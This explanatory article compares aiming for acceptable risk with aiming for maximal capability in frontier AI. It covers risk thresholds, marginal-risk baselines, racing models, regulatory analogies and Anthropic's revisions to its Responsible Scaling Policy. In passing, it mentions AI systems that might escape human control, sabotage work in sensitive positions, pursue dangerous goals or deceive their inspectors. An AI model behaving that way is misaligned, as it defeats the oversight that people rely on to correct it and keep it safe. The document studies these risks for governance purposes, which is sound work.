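# Acceptable risk versus maximal capability as a target in AI development

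## What it means to aim for acceptable risk instead of maximal capability

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Such a company can aim to build the most capable system that its money, chips and ideas allow. Alternatively, it can set an acceptable risk, meaning the highest chance of catastrophe it is willing to run, and build only systems that don't exceed it. The choice matters because many researchers, including some at these companies, think that very capable systems could help attackers make biological weapons or could escape human control. Most of the people such a catastrophe would harm have no part in the decision.

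Suppose a company has the chips and the design for a model well beyond anything it has built. It can start training this month, or wait a year and use the time for research on controlling the model, testing, and better security against theft. Its staff estimate (the figures are invented) that the model has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in its first year of use if training starts now, and a 0.5 percent chance if the company waits.

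A company that aims for maximal capability starts now. It considers the 2 percent risk of disaster only insofar as a disaster would hurt the business, and weighs that against a year of lost customers and perhaps a lost lead. A company that aims for acceptable risk cannot decide until it has set a limit. With a limit of 1 percent it waits, with a limit of 3 percent it starts now, and with a limit of 0.1 percent even a year's wait is too short. Aiming for acceptable risk therefore doesn't always mean moving slowly, since a generous limit or an optimistic risk estimate makes the two targets identical in practice.

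### The vocabulary of risk

Safety engineers describe a risk by the probability of a harm and its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international safety standard. For example, a risk might be a 2 percent chance per year of an event that kills at least a thousand people. Both the probability and the severity need to be stated. A 2 percent chance of a thousand deaths and a 0.002 percent chance of a million deaths each come to twenty expected deaths, yet few people would regard them as the same risk.

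A risk acceptance criterion is the written rule for deciding whether an assessed risk is low enough to proceed. It need not contain a number. For example, a criterion could require developers to reduce the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be far out of proportion to the gain. A risk threshold does contain a number, because it states the limit as a probability and a severity. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives a sample threshold of no more than a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

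A capability threshold is a limit defined by what a model can do, which developers use as a proxy for risk. OpenAI's "High" threshold, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". Most companies' safety frameworks, the published policies that match capabilities to safeguards, rely on such thresholds. *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that once a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm, the developer must also ask whether the model is safe to deploy or train further with safeguards in place.

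Capability is only a loose proxy for risk. A capability shows that a harm is possible, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, but it leaves out much of what determines how likely the harm is, such as who the attackers are. For example, skill at finding software flaws is far more dangerous before defenders have fixed them than after.

Absolute risk is the total risk a system poses, whatever other developers do. In the example, it is the whole 2 percent. Marginal risk is the risk the system adds to a chosen baseline. If models already on the market create a 1.8 percent chance of the same catastrophe, and the new one brings the total to 2 percent, its marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points. Companies increasingly use marginal risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains that they do so because catastrophes are so rare, and depend so much on circumstances,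 that it is often possible to compare risks but not to estimate an absolute probability.

A marginal risk assessment then depends heavily on its baseline. The baseline may be a human without AI, the technology of 2023, the company's own previous model or a competitor's current one, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found developers inconsistent in specifying which they use. Suppose a company allows each model to add 0.25 points of risk and measures each against the previous one. Ten models that each add 0.2 points all pass, and the total rises by two points without anyone deciding that it should. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" effect. A blog post, *marginal risk is bs*, makes a cruder objection that is hard to dismiss. With only three to ten frontier developers, one developer's share of the risk should be only three to ten times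 smaller than the whole, and a tenth of an intolerable risk may still be intolerable.

### Four ways to state the trade-off

People who argue about the two targets often disagree first about how capability and risk relate. One common view is that risk is a constraint, and the developer should make capability *C* as large as it can while keeping *R*(*C*, *M*) ≤ *R*\*, where *R* is the risk, *M* the strength of the safeguards and *R*\* the limit. Campos and colleagues note that for any limit and any level of capability, there is a minimum strength of safeguards that keeps the risk within the limit, so fixing two of the three determines the third. They add that developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks. Capability is then the main thing a developer can adjust, so a limit on risk becomes a limit on what to build. Company safety frameworks reflect this view, as do the European and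 American laws about them and a proposal to cap existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably final, at one percent per month.

Economists who calculate how much risk the benefits of AI would justify look for the value of *C* at which benefits minus expected harm, *B*(*C*) − *D*(*C*), is largest. This approach rules out no level of risk in advance, so a big enough benefit, such as cures for most diseases, can justify a big risk. Some company frameworks weigh benefits too. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to dangerous technologies under high uncertainty, because it copes badly with harms that nobody can quantify. A single total also doesn't show whether the people who benefit are the ones who bear the risk.

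Campaigners for pacing AI want to slow the growth of capabilities deliberately so that safety work and oversight can keep up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this view mathematically. It uses a hazard rate, the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given month if it has not happened yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month gives a probability of about 11 percent over a year. Part of the hazard comes from using a model of a given capability, and the rest comes from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research lowers both. With Gan's illustrative numbers, a year of it cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. But delay also adds risk, because the world spends more months exposed to the hazard at each level. If the safety research did nothing to lower the hazard, waiting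 could increase the overall risk.

Finally, a developer or a government can set a fixed limit on capability, *C* ≤ *C*\*, and refuse to exceed it regardless of current risk estimates. Some proposals do this by deliberately building systems that are less capable than they could be, for instance by leaving out the ability to act independently. A fixed limit avoids arguments over probabilities each time a new model is ready, but it also gives up the benefits of any system above the limit that would have turned out to be safe.

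Real policies mix these approaches. OpenAI's November 2026 proposal for capability limits that move as safeguards improve falls between a stopping point and a managed rate. Anthropic's policy started as a constraint, with a promise to pause, and later gave more weight to comparison with rivals.

### Carlsmith's account of restraint

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject for himself, describes the problem as keeping a developer's capability frontier inside its safety range. The frontier is the most powerful system the developer has built or deployed so far, and the range extends to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. Carlsmith names three abilities that affect whether a developer can do this. Safety progress extends the range, for example through better control over a model's motives. Risk evaluation tracks where the frontier and the edge of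 the range lie. Capability restraint is the ability to hold back when the next step would cross that edge.

Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. The explorers carry a heat-lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress) and a weak flashlight (risk evaluation). They also need the discipline to stand still until the lamp has melted the slime ahead, because the lamp can't protect them if they keep walking regardless.

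What counts as "safely" depends on how much risk is acceptable. Carlsmith notes that the picture works for any fixed safety standard, such as a given probability of failure. The range therefore has no definite limit until somebody chooses that probability. With the same technology and evidence, a developer that tolerates a 5 percent chance of disaster has a wider range than one that tolerates 0.1 percent.

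Carlsmith's central argument in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026) is that safety work takes time, and in some realistic cases humanity will need more time than unrestrained development allows. Carlsmith writes that anyone who accepts this but still opposes restraint has, in effect, a plan to die in those cases.

Carlsmith also criticizes supporters of restraint, some of whom would hold AI back even where the risk is 1 percent or less, or would demand something like a formal proof of safety before letting development resume. Delay has its own dangers, since people keep dying of conditions that advanced AI might cure, and nuclear war and engineered pandemics remain possible. For Carlsmith, the main consideration is how fast the risk from AI falls with each further year of waiting. He therefore prefers checks at every new level of capability to one long pause,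 and wants a real way to approve the next step as well as to block it. His position is something of a hybrid. As in the constraint view, developers must meet a standard before each step, but the dangers of further delay help decide how strict that standard should be.

### When several developers compete

With more than one developer, one company's caution doesn't determine the outcome by itself. A company with a lead can "burn" it, in Carlsmith's phrase, by spending time on safety without falling behind, but only for as long as the lead lasts. A company can also drop out of the race, but the developers who stay in continue to pose the risk it wanted to avoid. Competition also hinders safety work directly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that racing shortens the time for which AI systems of a given capability can contribute to safety research before stronger ones replace them.

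Carlsmith thinks it may be too gloomy to assume, as many people do, that AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if a rival country does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. Rushing makes sense if the rival is rushing, because it lowers the risk by ten points and you would rather win. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10 percent to 50, and winning may well not be worth that. Both racing and waiting are then stable, a situation called a stag hunt, and which one happens depends on what each side believes about the other. The argument fails if one side does not believe in the danger, because that side will rush anyway, as Carlsmith acknowledges.

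Gan's model of companies is less reassuring. Three labs compete for a commercial prize, and each considers only its own share of the danger its speed creates. They pass through the "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power goes to capability research would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the probability to 4.1 percent. Requiring every lab to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, with no limit on speed, would cut the probability only to 53.6 percent. If a single lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and risk falls much less than under the common rule.

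Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI forecasts, and fitted the strength of competition so that the labs would race at that speed. The comparison between rules is therefore more informative than any of the risk levels, though the size of the difference also depends on the assumptions. The 4.1 percent comes from the common rule, which maximises the labs' joint payoff and leaves out losses to everyone else. It is therefore the risk that would suit three companies acting together, not a risk that the public has accepted.

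Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the main voluntary agreement among American companies, on September 29, 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but does not address how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, an agreement like that can lower risk through better safety work, but it does not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from going faster.

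### Whether safety really costs capability

All of this assumes that safety and capability trade off against each other, which some researchers doubt. They question the idea of an alignment tax (or safety tax), the usefulness a model loses when its developer makes it behave as intended. According to *The case for a negative alignment tax*, the tax on nearly all frontier models has turned out to be negative. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, is far more useful than the raw text predictor it was built from. If that pattern holds, a company that wants the best product will do much of the safety work to get it.

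Two papers support a milder version. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats safety as one aspect of performance, since nobody wants an unsafe agent, and says some design choices may improve both safety and performance. It still predicts trade-offs, and advises developers to measure them and to improve the performance of safe designs. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers added synthetic data to a model's early training. This improved the model's alignment and only marginally affected its general capabilities.

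Other results point the opposite way. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several studies in which safety training damaged the reasoning of models that work through problems step by step, or reasoning training made such models less safe. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) sensibly concludes that developers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that a loss is unavoidable.

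The size of the tax is an empirical question, and it varies with the method. But these studies measure what a safety technique does to a model that already exists, whereas the company in the opening example faces a year's wait for evidence about a model that nobody has trained. A helpful and well-behaved product does not shorten that wait. Better scores on safety tests also don't prove that total risk has fallen. *Safetywashing* (2024) questions whether such tests measure anything distinct from general capability, and a more capable model can score better while being able to do more damage. A short post, *There's probably a tradeoff between AI capability and safety*, argues that for almost any agent that achieves a goal safely, some other agent achieves more of it unsafely. The post presents this as probable and does not prove it. If it is right, safety work can improve the safe options,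 but the temptation to go beyond them will remain.

The optimists' argument narrows the dispute, because both targets lead a company to do the same work when safety makes a product better. The targets differ on work that customers never notice, such as guarding a model against theft, and most of all on whether to wait.

### How other industries decide what is safe enough

Nuclear power, aviation and medicine faced the same question decades ago. Behrens and Özcan compared these industries with AI in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* and found that in all three, government agencies define the acceptable level of risk and companies must show that they meet it. Some of these agencies use explicit numbers. The American and French reactor figures below come from Behrens and Özcan, and the British and aviation figures come from Ziosi and colleagues.

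| Who sets the figure | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Damage to a reactor's core | Below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Large release of radioactivity | Below 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year |
| French nuclear regulator (ASN) | Reactor failure | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year |
| UK Office for Nuclear Regulation | Death | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000 |
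| US Federal Aviation Administration | Failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight-hour |

A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. A country with a hundred reactors, all exactly at the American limit, should expect one case of core damage per century. Campos and colleagues calculate that the aviation figure comes to one catastrophic failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. France tolerates a tenth of the risk that the United States does from the same kind of event, so engineering alone does not determine the limit. British regulators rely less on fixed figures and require operators to bring risks "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator who wants to stop reducing risk must show that further safety measures would cost disproportionately more than they would achieve.

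Medicines have no such universal number. A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration weighs a drug's benefits against its harms for the patients who take it, and may accept side effects in a cancer treatment that it would not accept in a headache pill. This approach accepts risk in exchange for benefits, but with two protections. The agency that makes the judgment does not sell the drug, and the patients who bear the risk are also the ones who stand to benefit. A catastrophe caused by AI, by contrast, would harm people who had never used the product.

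These industries also compare new systems with existing practice. European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

Regulators cannot simply apply the method to AI. The aviation limit rests on long experience of flight. Reactor core damage is too rare to estimate from past cases, but engineers can trace the sequences of faults that would lead to it and combine the probabilities of the steps. Frontier AI has no comparable record of failures, and a model has no parts, like a reactor's pumps and valves, with known failure rates. Its uses are open-ended, and some of the risk comes from people who will look for gaps in the safeguards, so past frequencies,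 if there were any, would be a poor guide to the future.

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, adds two differences between AI and the older industries. The worst possible accident in those industries falls far short of human extinction, and a sufficiently capable AI system might deceive its inspectors, which a reactor cannot do.

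Many safety regimes were created only after a disaster. Behrens and Özcan recall that the United States passed its dam safety law in 1978, after several dams, including the Teton Dam, had failed. Learning this way depends on surviving the first failure. For AI, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that there are still no widely shared criteria for when a risk passes from acceptable to intolerable.

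### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) of the Centre for the Governance of AI argue against abandoning risk thresholds and testing only for capabilities. Risk thresholds are more principled because they state directly how much harm, at what probability, would be too much. A capability threshold on its own includes no reason for being set at a particular level. But testers can check whether a model has reached it, whereas nobody can yet estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe reliably.

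They therefore advise a company to define risk thresholds first, use them to help set its capability thresholds, and for now rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to proceed. If risk estimates become more reliable, the risk thresholds should play a more direct role.

Campos and colleagues describe one way to do the middle step. A developer surveys experts in several rounds, asking which hacking tasks a model would have to master before a criminal group's chance of getting malicious software into a large American company rose by ten percentage points. Those tasks become the test. This ties the test result to an estimate of real-world risk, and critics can dispute either the ten-point threshold or the experts' reasoning. The result still depends on the quality of the experts' guesses, and a company that chooses the experts who assess its own model has an obvious interest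 in the answer.

That is partly why both groups of authors ultimately want someone other than the developer to set the number. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds. Campos and colleagues want regulators to do so through democratic processes, as in other dangerous industries. Until that happens, they ask developers to state their own limits openly and consult the public. They observe that a company that states no limit still has one, implicit in the safeguards it chooses, and outsiders mostly cannot tell what it is.

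## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from a promise to pause to a comparison with rivals

In September 2023 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from a frontier developer. In it, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the Centre for the Governance of AI, counts eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and withdrew the promise. Its remaining commitments to delay depend on what its competitors do.

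### How the promise to pause worked

Anthropic built the 2023 policy from if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, the company had to have certain safeguards ready. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL, after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, which could give some dangerous information but little that a search engine couldn't. ASL-3 covered models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to some degree. The company left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had hoped to define them once it understood such models better.

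Anthropic promised to test its models whenever their effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes its promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models were outgrowing its safeguards. Version 2.0 of the policy, released in October 2024, kept this structure but listed the triggering capabilities separately from the safeguards. By March 2025 there were four main triggers, including capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

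| Threshold | What a model would have to be able to do | Safeguards required |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use such weapons | ASL-3: filters that block dangerous requests, vetting of users exempt from the filters, controls against theft of the model |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons programs of moderately resourced states | ASL-4, never defined in detail |
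| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, plus a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, never defined in detail |

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that keep risks "below acceptable levels". No version has defined "acceptable" numerically. The 2023 text illustrated the severity of harm at issue, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no probability. The numbers in the policy concern capabilities and testing schedules. In practice, a risk was acceptable if Anthropic had the safeguards that matched the model's capabilities, and Anthropic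 judged both. The policy thus contained capability thresholds and a risk acceptance criterion, but no risk threshold.

The policy also had an escape clause, which in 2023 applied only to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 made this exception much broader in 2024 and already based it on marginal risk. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, on the grounds that its additional risk would then be small. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

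Anthropic mostly followed the letter of its policy and changed requirements that proved awkward. Its 2024 review, reproduced on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), found that one round of tests had finished three days late and that some tests had skipped basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The new version of the policy doubled the testing interval to six months. In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft.

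The automation threshold caused the most difficulty. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but said that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than the company liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped that threshold and kept only the higher one.

### What version 3.0 contains

The new policy took effect on February 24, 2026. It opens with a table with one column for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and another for what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The rows cover help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones that could do far more damage than COVID-19, sabotage by AI systems in sensitive positions, and the automation of research. The list no longer includes radiological and nuclear weapons, and the policy does not explain why.

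For known weapons, Anthropic's own plans nearly match its recommendations for developers. It will keep its ASL-3 protections unconditionally and expects to meet its own recommendation. The plans and recommendations differ most on automated research. For such research, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that a developer make a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by the most powerful states, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. The argument must also cover the developer's own staff, up to the chief executive, and the possibility that the model itself has dangerous goals. This would probably require security close to RAND Security Level 4, a standard for resisting theft by states. Anthropic's own plan is a list of activities, including ambitious security research, regular tests of its models' behavior, and central logs of its AI development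 that AI systems check for trouble. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee on its own how safe AI this advanced would be.

A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets dated goals for this work. For example, Anthropic aims by January 2027 to have an internal team that is better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its public bug bounty. It calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, and says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot meet it. By April 2026 it had met its goal of launching security research projects and replaced it with more detailed goals.

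Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report covering its public models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks. In each report, the company assesses the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. If Anthropic finds that industry-wide risk is high, and proceeds partly because its own share is small, it must also compare itself with its competitors and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that has no financial stake in Anthropic and appoints some of its directors, must approve any report that relies heavily on this comparison. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide.

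The policy requires outside experts to review a report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. The reviewers see a nearly complete text and may publish their disagreements. Anthropic says it wants outside review more often, but that there are no established organizations or procedures for it.

### When Anthropic would delay now

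Appendix A of the policy lists the commitments that depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do | Would it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
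| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

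The table leaves out a close race in which at least one rival has weaker safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*, considers this the most likely situation and presumes Anthropic would go ahead. Williams and Freund add that the policy doesn't make clear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even its unconditional commitments.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, most recently with version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026. Version 3.1 stated explicitly that the company may pause in other circumstances too, and the current text says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Neither statement obliges it to pause. Version 3.2 allowed the Trust to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new weapons as the point where a model can replace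 one of the few hundred specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

Anthropic has had the most trouble defining "highly capable", on which both commitments to delay depend. In version 3.0 it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress. Doubling the speed means fitting two years' growth into one, so models that would normally become the equivalent of 9 times bigger in a year would have to become the equivalent of 81 times bigger.

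AI could make research dramatically faster while other factors, such as a chip shortage, slow it down by as much. Anthropic decided in version 3.4 that this would not meet the threshold, because the existing trend could continue. The company could therefore come to rely much more on AI to do its research without triggering either commitment. In August 2026 Anthropic judged that its models had not reached the threshold, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide to that month's Risk Report.

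### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Holden Karnofsky helped invent policies of this kind in 2023, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy. Speaking for himself in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He wanted the policies to push companies to build safeguards, give lawmakers tested practices to copy, and spread agreement about the risks.

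The old policy achieved some of this. Karnofsky credits it with Anthropic's filters against weapons requests, which needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities. The filters were achievable, but the higher levels seemed to require protection against the spies of major states. A RAND report calls its top security level "currently not possible". Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that their models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the requirements in time without a pause, potentially of years, or restrictions that amounted to one.

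Karnofsky also found that the promise distorted the company's judgment of risk. Declaring that a model had crossed a line could be extremely damaging to Anthropic, so the company was under enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure. Mowshowitz takes up a critic's reply that if a company can't trust its own measurements when the results would hurt it, its experiment in self-government has failed. The critic seems right, and Karnofsky partly agrees, writing that the matter cannot be left to the companies.

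The thresholds also didn't give the clear warning Anthropic had hoped for. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer show that its models posed a low risk of helping amateurs make weapons. Nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone" and expects companies to spend a long time in it. He argues that a company that paused there would look as though it were raising a false alarm.

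Anthropic's official justification, however, is competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. The world could end up less safe as a result. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

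### Whether stopping alone would make the world less safe

The argument is that pausing alone would increase the total risk, which is a stronger claim than that it would achieve little. Suppose three developers each add 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of catastrophe (the figures are again invented), for a total of about 6 percent. If one stops, the total falls to 4 percent unless the other two become more dangerous as a result, and the pause does harm only if their combined risk rises above 6 percent. They might take the paused company's customers and researchers and speed up, or they might be more careless without its example and its safety research. Anthropic doesn't estimate the size of these effects. In Gan's model, one lab's slower pace still lowers the risk somewhat, which supports the claim that stopping alone achieves little, but not the claim that it makes matters worse.

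A pause spares the world exposure to a dangerous model only until a rival releases an equally dangerous one, which might take three weeks or a year. Anthropic's commitment to delay when it has a clear lead fits this reasoning. But the commitment applies only if the company has "clear evidence" of the lead, so uncertainty excuses it from delaying. Karnofsky says that developers find it very hard to know how good their competitors' safeguards are and, to a significant extent, how capable their competitors' unreleased models are.

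The argument also assumes that rivals would not join a pause. Karnofsky rejects the idea that developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, which they could escape by agreeing to hold back. He says some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity, but he doesn't name them, so outsiders cannot check the claim. If he is right, this is the case in which Carlsmith's stag hunt fails because one side doesn't believe in the danger. But rivals don't always press ahead. By August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Delaying a model's release is a smaller sacrifice than delaying its training, however.

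If every developer uses the argument, each can point to the others, conclude that its own contribution is small and carry on, and the total risk is then as high as if nobody had a policy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change by describing a scenario in which others go ahead and Anthropic adds no risk to what they create, but if every developer said this about itself, they could not all be right.

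Appendix A is meant to prevent this outcome, but it would fail if every company copied it. Anthropic promises to match its competitors once all of them can argue strongly that their most capable models are safe. If each company waits for the others to reach that standard, none of them has to act first. It would work better for each company to promise to delay if the others promise the same, because they could all make that promise on the same day. Karnofsky admits that the commitments mostly signal intentions, and that solving the coordination problem would take a different mechanism. He is wary of stricter terms because they could force a costly pause that nobody thinks is a good idea.

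He also accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, which he has described in a private document. He objects to promising one in advance, because so much depends on the politics at the time and on what evidence could persuade others. That is a reasonable objection to a rigid rule, but without a promise the public has no way to predict when Anthropic would stop.

### Objections from outside

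Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects mainly that Anthropic broke its word. His *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust* quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear and in bold on the policy's second page. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls in the comments on Karnofsky's essay that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. People chose jobs and decided whether to support Anthropic partly on that understanding.

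Karnofsky replies that the policy was always open to revision and that his own writing had always included escape clauses. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Hubinger says he was describing where the limits were, not promising that they would never change. Drake Thomas, another employee, concedes more, writing that the 2023 text and many employees' statements gave "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than was justified, and that this showed poor judgment. The 2024 escape clause weakens the charge, but it covered cases where a rival had passed a threshold first, whereas the new policy allows Anthropic to pass one first.

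Mowshowitz does not think Anthropic should have paused just because it had said it would, and he would rather it back away from the promise openly now than quietly later. He objects that everything in the new text depends on "strong arguments" whose strength Anthropic itself judges, and that no model has to pass a set test before release. The Responsible Scaling Officer still approves release decisions but has no fixed standard to apply. Karnofsky answers that nobody yet knows enough to write a good list of required safeguards for much more capable models. He would like a system like the regulation of medicines, in which developers make their case and someone else judges it. Mowshowitz thinks that would be dangerous too, because a government could use a veto over new models as leverage for other purposes.

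Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, said the change showed Anthropic moving its safety plans into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping pace with capabilities. He welcomed the published risk assessments and roadmaps, but worried that without fixed thresholds there could be a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. Karnofsky's grey zone comes closest to a reply. If the evidence doesn't change sharply at any point, a threshold gives a false impression of precision, and people argue about which side of it a model is on. This addresses the difficulty of measuring risk better than it addresses the worry about gradual danger, since even an arbitrary threshold makes somebody stop and decide.

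Williams and Freund began with a negative view of the new policy and ended with a more positive one. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, whereas publishing a report in which it admits to high risk and justifies going ahead will not. They also point out that Anthropic used to begin with strong future safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them, while it now begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead. Other companies might copy the weaker promises without publishing the reports.

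They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, and so fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to play down its marginal risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third option because they think it better to be honest about real constraints than to keep a commitment that the company won't follow in practice. But Anthropic still has a reason to play down its marginal risk, since the new policy also lets it proceed on the basis of that risk. It must now show its reasoning and get the approval of the board and the Trust.

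Williams and Freund suggest further promises that would be little burden, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals or board approval for every model above a certain capability. They also think that a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for the laws that would solve it. Karnofsky responds that political interest in strict regulation has been much weaker than he had hoped, and that admitting what companies won't do alone may help make the case for it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later called for the industry to slow down. The Trust's new power to request outside reviews partly addresses another of Williams and Freund's complaints, that Anthropic is "grading its own homework".

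### How a Risk Report judges the risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February, the first under the new policy, runs to about a hundred pages and expresses its conclusions in words.

| Threat | Overall rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by an AI model in a sensitive position | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
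| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

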